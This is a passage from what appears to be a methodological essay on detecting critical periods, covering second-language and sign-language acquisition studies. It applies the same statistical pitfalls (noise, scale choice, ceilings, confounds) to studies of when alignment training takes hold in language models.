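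A significance test would not settle the question either, because in a sample of two million almost any departure from a straight line is significant. If each answer counts as independent, the change in slope among Spanish speakers improves the fit by about 12,900 points on the BIC scale, against a penalty of about 15. That is overwhelming evidence for a break by BIC, even though the improvement in R² is negligible. It is more useful to measure how much the slope changes and to check whether a smooth curve would describe the change just as well.

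Hakuta and colleagues partly answered the second question. They fitted loess curves, which estimate each point from people of similar ages and so can bend anywhere. The curves declined smoothly at every level of education and explained at most 0.018 more of the variance than straight lines did. But the researchers fitted a separate loess curve for each level of education and the break models to all levels together, so the figures do not show which description is better for Spanish speakers.

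In 2004 the sociologist Gillian Stevens criticised the study for excluding immigrants who said they spoke only English, many of whom may have learned it best. She also argued that the broad age categories could blur a break, and that letting the straight line explain as much variance as possible left little for a break to explain. Wiley, Bialystok and Hakuta replied in 2005 with new analyses in *New Approaches to Using Census Data to Test the Critical-Period Hypothesis*. When they selected people by birthplace, which brought back those who spoke only English, the change in slope added at most 0.0062. When they used exact ages, from a 1 percent sample weighted to represent the full population, it added at most 0.0039.

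These analyses deal well with the objections about the sample and the age categories. Wiley and colleagues defend the order of the terms by replying that a variable should stay out of a model if it adds little to the fit. Vanhove agrees, since the test is meant to find out whether a break adds anything to a line. That is a good reason to test the line first, but not to judge the result by R², because, as Vanhove also notes, other measures can favour a break even when R² barely rises.

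Stevens's earlier study of 8,046 immigrants, from the same census, had found a smooth curve, but this is no evidence against a break because her equation contained no term that could have produced one. *A Test of the Critical Period Hypothesis for Language Learning* (2008), by the economists Chiswick and Miller, uses the 2000 census and estimates a separate effect for each of 64 ages at migration, so its equation doesn't impose a shape on the curve. Self-rated English declined more or less steadily, with no sharp drop at any age. This is good evidence against a sudden drop, but a break can also be a change of slope, which would be harder to see.

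### The same test and the opposite bend

Birdsong and Molis (2001), in *On the Evidence for Maturational Constraints in Second-Language Acquisition*, repeated Johnson and Newport's experiment with the same materials and 61 native speakers of Spanish. The overall correlation between age of arrival and score was −0.77, as in the original, but the pattern within groups was reversed. The correlation was −0.24 among those who arrived by age 16 and −0.69 among those who arrived later.

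Piecewise regression confirmed the difference. In Johnson and Newport's data, a break at age 18 improved the fit and the curve was flatter after it, so their conclusion about the shape was largely right, even though correlations could not establish it. The new data formed the stretched 7, with a steeper decline after a break at 27.5. Both studies would pass a test that looked only for a break, although they contradict each other about what happens to adults who start later. A prediction therefore has to specify whether the slope becomes steeper or flatter, and in what age range.

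Birdsong and Vanhove discuss two objections from defenders of the critical period. Michael Long argued that the test was too easy for the Spanish speakers, so early starters bunched up near the maximum score. DeKeyser and Jenifer Larson-Hall blamed a few outliers, particularly one person who arrived at 35 and scored 166. But Birdsong and Molis had already removed the three lowest-scoring late arrivals and still found a decline. Johnson and Newport's sample also included someone who arrived at 18 and scored 163, arguably a more extreme outlier. Birdsong and Vanhove object to rejecting a test or a data point only after seeing which side it helps.

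Long's objection could explain the flat early stretch, because an easy test could create one. It does not explain why scores kept falling among the late arrivals, which is the part that conflicts with Johnson and Newport. Birdsong and Vanhove suggest that the true relation is a straight line, and that chance and the limits of the test make it appear to curve one way in some samples and the other way in others. Birdsong and Molis also suggest that the results may depend on which two languages are involved. We can't tell which of these explanations is right from two samples of about 50 people.

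### Breaks and smooth curves in training runs

In a model study, showing that a curve with a break fits better than a straight line is not enough, because many smooth processes produce curved results. The test can easily go wrong, as in the earlier example of a training run in which learning ability never changes. The final result in that example is 1 − exp(−0.05 × (100 − s)), where s is the starting point in percent of training. Suppose a researcher measures it without noise at ten starting points, from 0 to 90 percent.

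| Model fitted to the ten results | Parameters | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.75 |
| Line with the best single break (at about 65%) | 4 | 0.99 |
| Smooth cubic curve | 4 | 0.998 |

The curve has no break, yet a line with a break fits it far better than a straight line does. Correcting for the search for the break's location would not remove this improvement, because a straight line describes the curve badly. Only a comparison with a smooth curve shows that there is no break, since the cubic fits better than the broken line with the same number of parameters.

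A break should be claimed only if a model with one fits the data better than smooth curves do. *Ling 204*, a set of course notes on statistics for linguists, presents breaks, polynomials such as the cubic, and more flexible curves called splines as alternative ways to model the same kind of data. In the study of grammar learning from ages 8 to 25, a quadratic curve raised R² from 0.16 to 0.20, so a model with a break would have to exceed 0.20. Flege and colleagues fitted cubics to immigrants' scores and then looked for a break, but the slope of a cubic changes continuously, so a good cubic fit does not itself show where a break is.

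This comparison needs more starting points than the alignment studies have. The study by Sam and colleagues has only three, and both a line with a break at the middle point and a quadratic curve would fit those results exactly. Repeating each run with new training seeds would show whether the middle result lies off the straight line between the other two, but no number of repeats could show whether the curve breaks there or bends smoothly.

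With four starting points and one run at each, an F-test for a break fixed in advance has one degree of freedom left. F would then have to exceed 161 to be significant, compared with about 4 in a sample the size of DeKeyser's. If the researcher may also choose the position of the break, a bent line can pass exactly through any four results that curve consistently in one direction, and a cubic can pass through any four results. Comparing a single break with a smooth curve therefore takes at least five starting points, with repeated runs at each to show how much results vary by chance. Piepho and Ogutu also require repeated measurements for a confidence interval around the position of a break.

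A window in the middle of training has two breaks, so modeling it takes six parameters (a starting level, a starting slope, two changes of slope and the positions of the two breaks). Only data from at least seven starting points could contradict such a model.

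## How noise and the choice of scale create or hide a break

Even in a study with enough starting points, chance differences between learners or training runs can make a straight line look bent or hide a real break. The units used to report results can also change the shape of the curve, even without noise.

### Why small studies contradict each other

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Johnson and Newport's comparison of their youngest group with native speakers had a power of 0.20 for a medium-sized difference, which means it had an 80 percent chance of missing one. Concluding that two groups are the same requires much higher power; Vanhove cites a recommendation of 0.95, which would take about 105 people in each group.

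Locating a bend takes far more people than that. To find out how many, Hartshorne and colleagues treated their own participants as the whole population and simulated studies by sampling from them at random. They simulated 2,500 studies at each of three sizes: 69 people (the size of Johnson and Newport's study, including its native speakers), 275 people (more than any earlier study except those based on the census), and 11,371 people (the immersion learners in their own analysis of final attainment). They ran three standard analyses on each simulated study.

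| Analysis | With 69 people | With 11,371 people |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the correlations before and after a starting age of 16 | varies enough to cover all the conflicting published results | rarely substantial |
| Youngest group that scores significantly below native speakers | could be almost any group | always the same, those who started at age 1 |
| Starting age at which the decline steepens | usually not found | early or middle childhood |

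With 275 people, the results still varied widely, so Johnson and Newport's large gap between correlations and the small or absent gaps in later studies could all have come from the same population. In the simulations, most small samples missed a bend that the full data contained, so a small study that finds no break is weak evidence for a straight line.

Hartshorne and colleagues conclude that a reliable study of final attainment needs more than 10,000 people. They add that the choice of test or population may still matter, but that showing this would also take very large samples. The figure probably depends on their method, because their simulated studies include the noise of a ten-minute online quiz. A study that used a longer test and more carefully selected people might need fewer people.

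### Three kinds of noise in a model's score

In a timing study, each training run corresponds to one person in a human study. Asking one model ten thousand questions gives a precise score for that model but reveals little about how much other runs with the same timing would differ, just as testing one immigrant at great length reveals little about the variation among people who arrived at the same age.

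Sampling noise comes from the choice of test questions and from the randomness with which a model picks its words. If a model complies with 10 percent of 300 harmful requests, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points. Small tests are much noisier. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment that ran nine models on mathematics tests 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to generate answers. The standard deviations of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 points. One test had only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer added about 3 points.

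Checkpoint noise is the rise and fall in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next. It continues even late in training, so the final score depends partly on when training stops. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that scores on a science test varied within a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints for models with one billion weights.

This noise can reverse a conclusion. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models for 500 steps on artificial sequences of brackets before pretraining them normally for 10,000 steps. They compared these models with ordinary ones in 12 combinations of model size and training text, using both the last checkpoint and the average of six checkpoints from the second half of training.

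On general tests of knowledge and comprehension, the last checkpoint and the average agreed about the direction of the effect in all 12 cases. On a grammar test, they disagreed in six. In one case the last checkpoint showed a gain of 2.9 points from the brackets, while the average showed a loss of 0.3. In a longer run, the model with the bracket training was 10.3 points behind on grammar after 42 billion tokens, which would have looked like serious damage if the study had stopped there, but it was only 1.2 points behind after 63 billion.

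Seed noise comes from the random starting weights and the order of the training data. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured it in pretraining in *PolyPythias*, training 45 new models and adding five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five model sizes. Average accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but individual answers were not. Agreement between seeds settled at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62 percent of the time.

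There were also two outliers, both among the ten runs of the largest model. If one run in five were an outlier, a study with one run at each of five starting points would include at least one outlier about two-thirds of the time. A careful researcher would probably have noticed these two because their training loss (the error in predicting the next token) spiked visibly, but seed noise is harder to catch without such a warning.

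Changing just one source of randomness seems to produce most of this noise. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation in loss among five runs of a model with 300 million weights was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the variances from the two sources added, the last figure would be about 0.0105, though five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely.

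The usual error bar covers only sampling noise. It can't cover seed noise when there is only one run per starting point, as in Tice and colleagues' study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes this way, then reran the same recipe with a new seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling variation. These were fine-tuning runs, which take little compute to repeat.

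Pretraining researchers have looked for ways to estimate noise with less compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports repeating only the last tenth of a run three times with different data. The average score varied by just 0.1 points, but the three runs shared their starting weights and the first nine-tenths of their training, so the estimate leaves out any differences that arise earlier. Similarly, branching models from a shared checkpoint in a timing study makes their comparison less noisy, but the result might be peculiar to that checkpoint.

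Heineman and colleagues suggest using the spread among the final checkpoints of one run to estimate noise. They trained 20 models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders, and found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between models also tended to vary more between checkpoints (R² = 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). The checkpoint spread is therefore a good way to identify noisy benchmarks, but it is less useful as an error bar because it can correlate closely with the variation between models without being the same size.

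Averaging over checkpoints reduces checkpoint noise but can't remove a difference that lasts for the whole run. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore repeated one of their comparisons with three seeds. The average gain on the general tests was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, while the effect on grammar was −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9. For the same models, then, seed noise can be negligible on one test and larger than the effect on another. Researchers who study alignment timing need to measure seed noise on their own safety tests. It may well be larger there, since *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which runs differed much more on material unlike their training data.

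Suppose attack success rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a study starts its intervention at 0, 20 and 60 percent of training, as Sam and colleagues did. With one run per starting time, the middle result would have to lie about 5 percentage points off the line between the other two to be statistically significant. With three runs per starting time, about 3 would be enough. Both figures assume the researchers already know the standard deviation.

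### Percentages and log-odds

The same results can form a straight line on one scale and a curve with a bend on another. Hartshorne and colleagues analysed their quiz scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong answers. They argue that a percentage point represents a larger change near 0 or 100 percent than near 50, so going from 95 to 96 percent is a bigger improvement than from 55 to 56. Most earlier studies of critical periods used percentages.

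Here is a straight line in log-odds, converted into percentages:

| Start | Log-odds | Percent correct | Fall from the previous start |
|---|---|---|---|
| earliest | 4 | 98 | |
| second | 3 | 95 | 3 points |
| third | 2 | 88 | 7 points |
| fourth | 1 | 73 | 15 points |
| latest | 0 | 50 | 23 points |

In percentages, this looks like a stretched 7, with little loss at first and a steep decline later. The scale can even reverse the direction of a bend. If log-odds fall from 4 to 2.8 and then to 2, the decline slows. But the corresponding percentages are 98, 94 and 88, so the decline in percentages speeds up. Only a researcher using log-odds would see the flattening that DeKeyser predicts.

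A true corner, where the slope changes abruptly, remains a corner on any other smooth scale that keeps the results in the same order, as long as the conversion between the scales isn't flat at that point. Converting percentages into log-odds, for example, can turn a line into a curve, but it can't create or remove a corner. A break that appears on only one of these two scales is therefore probably just curvature. This doesn't help much in practice, though, because a corner and a curve look alike when a study has only a handful of noisy points.

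### Scoring any of five answers

Safety tests can cause a similar distortion by allowing several attempts. Suppose a test counts an attack as successful if any of five answers complies with the harmful request. If each answer independently complies with probability p, the attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Compliance rates of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent per answer then become attack success rates of 23, 41, 67 and 92 percent.

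If the rate per answer rises steadily with delay, from 10 to 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, the any-of-five score rises from 41 to 67, 83, 92 and 97 percent. The steady increase looks like a steep rise that levels off, as if the first increase in delay did more harm than any later one.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of success. If one request in ten always works and the rest never do, the success rate stays at 10 percent however many attempts the test allows. Two interventions with the same rate per answer can therefore have very different any-of-five scores. The any-of-five score matters to an attacker who can try repeatedly, but a claim about the shape of a timing curve should hold for both that score and the rate per answer.

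### Ceilings and floors

A test with a limited range can create a real corner in the scores. Suppose that learners' command of a language falls steadily with starting age, and that a hard enough test would give them 115, 110, 105, 100, 95 and 90 points. On a test with a maximum of 100, they would score 100, 100, 100, 100, 95 and 90, which turns the straight line into a stretched 7. A floor, such as the score people get by guessing, can produce a stretched L, and a test with both limits can produce a stretched Z. All three bent curves in the literature could therefore come from a steady decline.

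A ceiling is hard to avoid when testing native speakers. Most native speakers in the study by Hartshorne and colleagues missed fewer than 3 of the 95 questions. The quiz still had a reliability of 0.66 for native speakers, compared with 0.86 for everyone, so their errors were not just carelessness. But the errors that distinguish very good speakers are rare. Preschool children say things like "runned" in only 0.75 percent of their utterances, so a researcher needs about 92 utterances for an even chance of hearing one.

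Log-odds don't solve this problem. They are infinite for a perfect score, so researchers commonly add half an answer to both the correct and the wrong count. On a 95-question test, the first error then lowers the log-odds by 1.1, while one more error near the middle of the scale lowers them by 0.04. A careless error therefore changes the log-odds more than 25 times as much near a perfect score as it does near the middle.

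Models have the same problem at the bottom of the scale. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that the accuracy of some small models barely varied across five seeds. These models were close to guessing, so the low variation did not show that the measurement was precise. Their loss was a more sensitive measure. For one type of model, the loss on unseen web text rose from 4.53 to 6.04 when the training data was the same text repeated 32 times. In a timing study, if all the models refuse nearly every harmful request, a flat curve with tiny error bars may only mean that the attacks were too weak.

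### The dispute over sudden abilities

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. As accuracy per digit rises from 50 to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, the share of correct answers goes from 0.1 to 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 percent. The model improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reports that when the three researchers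 gave credit for partly correct sums, the ability to add improved gradually with model size. More than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics.

Any pass mark can make a smooth trend look like a sudden break. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the pass rate of a model of size s as P(Z > τ), where Z is the model's underlying score and τ is the pass mark. Even if Z grows steadily with the logarithm of size, the pass rate can appear to rise abruptly. Reporting Z itself, where possible, avoids this problem.

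This explanation does not cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes a test of it on two collections of exam questions, using two continuous measures, the probability the model gives to the right answer and the squared error of its predictions. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level.

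Zhao and colleagues then showed that both sides had overlooked seed noise. They trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many sizes, the models split into one cluster that succeeded and another that mostly failed. As size increased, performance jumped with some seeds and rose smoothly with others. The share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size.

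The researchers found similar clusters in a language model with half a billion weights. They reset part of the model to random values 80 times, each time retraining it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mix, some of the retrained models answered in the required format and others almost never did. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so scoring answers as right or wrong had not created them. This method took less computation than 80 full pretraining runs, which might vary in other ways.

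There is also evidence of sudden changes within a single run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten seeds at each of five model sizes through training. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Copying attention patterns (which determine what earlier text the model draws on) from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it gave the earlier checkpoint much of the ability. This experiment is stronger evidence of a real change than the curve alone, because it identifies a change inside the model that affects the ability.

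The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps. Researchers still don't know which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

Timing studies are especially easy to misread when the results of individual runs fall into two clusters. Suppose an alignment intervention either takes hold or fails, and its chance of taking hold falls smoothly from 80 to 60, 40 and 20 percent across four starting points. With one run at each, 54 percent of such studies would find success up to some point and failure at every later one. They would appear to show a sharp break, but its position would depend on chance. Repeated runs at each starting point would reveal the smooth decline, provided the researchers report the individual results as well as the average.

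Averages can also hide a real break. In Baherwani and colleagues' runs, the same ability appeared at different steps with different seeds, so an average over the seeds would rise gradually even though every run had jumped. DeKeyser likewise expected the end of the critical period to vary somewhat from person to person, which would make the break look gradual in group data. If a window opens or closes when a model acquires some ability, aligning the runs by the step at which each one acquired it gives researchers a better chance of seeing the break.

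## Separating starting age from amount of exposure in language learners

Like noise and units, amount of exposure and age at testing can bend a curve of final attainment. People who start a language late usually hear and use less of it, and they are often older when researchers test them. Either difference could lower their scores without any change in learning ability. If exposure or age at testing changes suddenly at some starting age, the result could look like the end of a critical period.

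### Three variables, two facts

For anyone who keeps using a language after first meeting it,

starting age + years of exposure = age at testing

Any two of these numbers therefore fix the third. Take three invented immigrants:

| | Starting age | Years of exposure | Age at testing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 20 | 25 | 190 |
| Boris | 15 | 10 | 25 | 170 |
| Clara | 15 | 20 | 35 | 170 |

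Two language learners cannot differ in only one of starting age, years of exposure and current age. Suppose Ana and Boris are the same age, but Ana started ten years earlier. She then has ten more years of exposure. Clara has had as much exposure as Ana, but she started later and is older. Clara started at the same age as Boris, but she has had more exposure and is older.

Two different explanations fit these scores exactly. In the first, each year of delay lowers the score by 2 points, so the score is 200 − 2 × starting age. In the second, starting age has no effect, but each year of exposure adds 2 points and each year of life subtracts 2, so the score is 200 + 2 × exposure − 2 × age at testing. The two formulas give the same score for every possible immigrant, so testing more people would not help to choose between them.

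The same thing happens in a regression with all three variables:

score = a + b₁ × start + b₂ × exposure + b₃ × age at testing

Replacing age at testing with start + exposure gives

score = a + (b₁ + b₃) × start + (b₂ + b₃) × exposure

The data determine the two sums in brackets, but infinitely many combinations of b₁, b₂ and b₃ produce the same sums. Stevens, the critic of the census study, called this the age-length-onset problem in 2006.

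The three effects can be separated only with an assumption from outside the data. Most researchers test people who have had many years of exposure and assume that further years add nothing, which sets b₂ to zero and lets them estimate the other two effects. That assumption is doubtful if native speakers keep improving until about age 30, as Hartshorne and colleagues found. Their 2018 model instead assumed a particular shape for the learning curve.

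A bend in the effect of starting age is easier to estimate than the slope. If exposure and age at testing both have straight-line effects, neither can produce a bend at a starting age of 15. Suppose the decline eases from 3 points a year before 15 to 1 point a year after. A researcher could estimate the 2-point change in slope, but a decline that went from 2 points a year to none would fit the data equally well. The researcher could therefore tell that the decline eases at 15, but not whether it stops. Even that conclusion depends on the other effects being straight lines and on a year of exposure being equivalent for early and late starters.

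### What happens when researchers control for age anyway

The adjusted correlations that DeKeyser and colleagues reported in 2010 are partial correlations. A partial correlation measures how closely two variables are related after subtracting from each whatever a third variable predicts. With x for starting age, y for the score and z for age at testing, the formula is

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

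This adjustment had a huge effect across the whole age range. By Vanhove's calculation, the correlation between starting age and score shrank from −0.80 to −0.29 in North America and from −0.79 to −0.28 in Israel. The reason is that the participants' starting age and age at testing were almost the same variable. If both correlate with the score at −0.80, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between starting age and age at testing | Partial correlation of starting age with score |
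|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.77 |
| 0.90 | −0.31 |
| 0.95 | −0.21 |
| 0.99 | −0.09 |

Learning is the same in every row, so the weaker adjusted correlations among older arrivals in North America are poor evidence for a critical period. In Israel, the two ages were strongly correlated in every group, and the partial correlations differed less between groups (−0.51, −0.12 and −0.33, from youngest to oldest).

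Even if the two ages were only loosely related, controlling for age at testing would still leave the effect of a late start mixed with the effect of less exposure. Among people tested at 40, someone who started at 15 has had 25 years of exposure and someone who started at 10 has had 30. A study could instead recruit people of the same age, but starting age would then be strongly correlated with length of residence, as Vanhove notes.

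### Matching 240 Korean immigrants

Years of residence are also a crude measure of exposure, since one Korean immigrant may spend them mostly among English speakers and another mostly among other Koreans. Flege, Yeni-Komshian and Liu (1999), in *Age Constraints on Second-Language Acquisition*, tried to address this by comparing people whose later lives were similar. They tested 240 Korean speakers who had arrived in the United States between the ages of 1 and 23 and had lived there at least eight years. Ten native English speakers rated recordings of their English from 1 (very strong accent) to 9 (no accent), and a 144-sentence test measured their grammar.

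Both results got worse with age of arrival, but so did almost everything else that might help someone learn English. The correlation between age of arrival and years of American schooling was −0.92. Later arrivals also used English less and Korean more.

The researchers therefore picked pairs of 20-person groups that differed in one respect and matched in another. For comparison, they also picked two groups with the same difference in age of arrival but no matching.

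| Groups compared | Matched for | Accent rating | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived at 9.7 or 16.6 on average | nothing else | 5.9 and 3.4 | 92% and 79% |
| Arrived at 9.7 or 16.6 on average | American schooling | 5.2 and 3.6 | 83% and 81% |
| 15.1 or 8.9 years of American schooling | age of arrival | 5.0 and 5.0 | 87% and 80% |
| Used English often or seldom | age of arrival | 5.6 and 4.4 | 89% and 83% |

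With schooling matched, the earlier arrivals still had significantly better accents, but their advantage in grammar fell from 13 points to 2 and was no longer significant. Schooling and language use also seemed to help with different things. People with more American schooling did better on general rules, such as adding "-ed" for the past tense. People who used English more did better on facts about particular words, such as the "for" in "hope for rain". Flege and colleagues concluded that the age effect on grammar in earlier studies may have come from schooling and language use.

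Matching on schooling probably shrank the gap in grammar scores, but an age effect of several points could remain. From the published averages and standard deviations, the 95 percent confidence interval for the matched gap runs from about −5 to 9 points. In a later review, *A Non-critical Period for Second-language Learning*, Flege (2019) argues that the study had enough statistical power because the unmatched groups, which were just as small, did differ. But that only shows that groups of 20 can reveal a gap of 13 points.

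Matching also changed who was in the groups. The gap closed mainly because the early arrivals scored 9 points lower than those in the unmatched groups, while the late arrivals scored only 2 points higher. Matching required choosing early arrivals with unusually little American schooling, averaging 10.8 years instead of 14.4. People who arrive at nine or ten and then get so little schooling may also differ from other early arrivals in ways that lower their scores.

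Here too, age at testing equals starting age plus years in the country. The two groups had lived in the country for similar periods, about 14 and 15 years, so their average ages at testing must have been about 24 and 31. Ageing is unlikely to cause a stronger accent at 31, but this design can't separate its effect from that of a late start.

### A bend at the age of 12

Flege and colleagues also looked for a bend by comparing straight lines with cubic curves. For accents, the cubic explained 1.9 percentage points more of the variance across all 240 people, but only 1.0 more among those who arrived between ages 7 and 18, which was not significant. They therefore detected no bend in the accent curve near the supposed end of the critical period. For grammar, the cubic explained significantly more of the variance both overall (1.2 points) and among arrivals aged 7 to 18 (5.0 points), and the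 researchers placed the bend at about age 12.

The bend appeared in grammar, where matching nearly removed the age effect, but not in accents, where it remained. If a critical period caused both the bend and the age effect, we would expect them to appear together.

Language use also shifted at about the same age of arrival. Those who arrived before 12 generally used English more than Korean, and those who arrived later generally did not. If grammar depends on use, this shift could put a bend in the grammar curve without any change in learning ability. In a regression that controls only for years of residence, the bend would look like an effect of starting age.

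Compulsory English lessons in Korean schools also began at age 12. People who arrived at 21 had first encountered English at 13.7 on average, so age of arrival overstated their starting age by more than seven years. If those lessons had mattered much, scores should have fallen more gently with age of arrival among people who came after 12, because they had all started English at about the same age. Flege tested this by comparing 96 people who arrived between 4 and 11 with 96 who arrived between 13 and 20. Scores fell with age of arrival in both groups, and the slopes did not differ significantly. The lessons therefore probably explain little of the decline, although a test like this could easily miss a modest difference in slope.

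### Does input explain the whole difference?

Flege goes further and argues that the amount and quality of what people hear is the main reason early starters do better. He relies partly on an earlier study of 240 Italians who had lived in Ottawa for decades. Age of arrival explained 94 percent of the variance in average accent ratings across 20 groups of immigrants. The estimated share of English in all the language each person had heard over their lifetime, which he calls "Percent English Heard in Life", explained 92 percent.

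The measures of starting age and amount of exposure overlap, even though they appear to be closely matched rival explanations. The exposure estimate combines age at testing, length of residence and the share of the time people said they used English. Someone tested at 50 who arrived at 10 has spent 80 percent of their life in Canada, and someone who arrived at 20 has spent 60 percent. If both use English half the time, their exposure estimates are 40 and 30 percent, and the whole difference comes from age of arrival. The exposure estimate would therefore predict accents well even if only starting age mattered.

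The evidence on the quality of input comes from comparing men and women. Among the Italians who arrived by about age 12, women had better accents than men, but among those who arrived at 15 or later, women had worse accents. The late-arriving women also said they needed 28.6 months to speak English comfortably, compared with 16.4 for the men. Flege's explanation is that these men went out to work and heard native speakers, while the women usually stayed at home for the first few years and learned from male relatives with Italian accents. He infers this from how the immigrants typically lived, without a record of what they heard. Still, a difference in input is a more plausible cause of the reversal between men and women than the end of a critical period.

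DeKeyser rejected this kind of explanation in an earlier study (2000) of 57 Hungarian immigrants who had lived in the United States for at least ten years. Their grammar scores did not correlate with length of residence, and he concluded that differences in input "are not a good explanation for age effects". In his view, everyone loses the mental equipment for learning the abstract patterns of a language somewhere between early childhood and the late teens.

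The Korean data partly support DeKeyser. Flege reports that grammar scores correlated with length of residence at 0.39 in the full sample, at 0.23 among people with more than ten years of residence, and at a non-significant 0.12 among those with more than twelve. But excluding recent arrivals also narrows the range of residence, which by itself weakens a correlation. Flege's main objection is that DeKeyser did not ask how much English the Hungarians used or with whom, which could have affected their scores even if years in the country did not correlate with them.

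Defenders of a critical period could also argue that low proficiency causes low use, since people who find English hard may avoid speaking it. Flege and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 1999. Age of arrival is fixed before learning begins, whereas language use can depend on how well someone has learned. I think the Korean study provides good evidence that schooling and use account for part of the age effect on grammar, but its matched groups can't show that these factors account for all of it.

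### People who meet their first language late

Every immigrant in these studies already had a language, which could interfere with English, compete with it for time, or make it easier to learn. Mayberry and Kluender (2017), in *Rethinking the critical period for language*, argue that second-language learning is therefore a poor test of a critical period, because such a period, if one exists, should govern the learning of a first language, and a person who learned one language as a child can build on it when learning another.

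Hearing children almost never go without a first language. The exceptions, such as Genie, whom her family isolated until she was 13, also went without normal human contact, so nobody can say which deprivation caused the harm. Deaf children provide a better comparison. Some 90 to 95 percent are born to hearing parents, who typically don't sign. Many of these children can't hear enough speech to learn a spoken language, so they have no language they can fully perceive until they encounter signing at school or later. They grow up in ordinary families, and the delay depends mostly on decisions by parents and schools rather than on the child's talent for languages.

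Patrick Boudreault and Mayberry tested 30 such adults in 2006, asking them to judge whether sentences in American Sign Language (ASL) were grammatical. None reported having successfully learned a spoken language first. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, give the results:

| First exposure to ASL | Average years of use | Average age at testing | Correct answers |
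|---|---|---|---|
| from birth | 24.3 | 24.2 | 78% |
| age 5 to 7 | 37.6 | 43.2 | 68% |
| age 8 to 13 | 32.9 | 43.0 | 59% |

Guessing would give 50 percent. In most studies of immigrants, late starters have had less exposure. Here the group that started latest had used ASL for almost nine years longer than the native signers and still scored 19 points lower, so less exposure can't explain the lower score. Because age at testing is starting age plus years of use, they were also about 19 years older than the native signers. But age at testing doesn't explain the difference between the two groups of late starters, who were equally old. The group that started at 5 to 7 had used ASL for 4.7 years longer than the group that started latest, but this seems unlikely to account for a 9-point difference after more than three decades of practice.

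Cormier and colleagues ran a similar test with British Sign Language (BSL). They also checked whether the late starters really had no earlier language, for which Boudreault and Mayberry had relied on self-reports. They recruited 10 native signers, 11 people who started between ages 2 and 8, and 9 who started between 9 and 18. Each participant judged 120 filmed sentences and took tests of English reading and nonverbal reasoning. They excluded one native signer, whose score was far below the others', and 23 sentences that too many participants had got wrong.

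After adjustment for reading, reasoning and years of signing, accuracy fell as starting age rose to about 8 and showed no reliable change beyond that. This is the stretched L that DeKeyser looks for. But the researchers do not conclude that a critical period ends at 8. The late group's average reading age was 13.4 years, compared with 10.7 for the early group, and within the late group those who had started BSL latest were the best readers. They had probably learned English as a first language and BSL as a second. The flat part of the curve therefore seems to come from a different kind of learner, much as the bend at 12 among the Koreans may have come from a different pattern of language use.

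If that is right, late starters who learned a first language early should do better than late starters who did not. Mayberry tested this more directly in an earlier study that Cormier and colleagues describe. She compared late first-language learners, who had been deaf from early on and first learned ASL between ages 9 and 13, with second-language learners, who had learned English normally, lost their hearing later in childhood and then learned ASL. When repeating ASL sentences from memory, the second-language learners did better than the late first-language learners and about as well as people who had learned ASL as a first language between 5 and 8.

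This comparison helps distinguish two versions of the critical period hypothesis. In one, the capacity to learn languages survives only if a child uses it early. In the other, it declines with age regardless. Both predict that a late first language will go badly, but only the second predicts the same for every late second language. Cormier and colleagues found no significant difference between native signers and the late starters who probably knew English, which fits the first version. But with nine people in each group, the test could have missed quite a large difference.

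### What still confounds the evidence from sign languages

Commentators on the 2017 article took positions ranging from no critical period to several that end at different ages for different parts of language. In their reply, Mayberry and Kluender (2018) report broad agreement that delaying a first or second language during childhood lowers final attainment. The disputes are about whether the decline continues through adulthood, and whether late first-language and late second-language learning differ in kind or only in degree.

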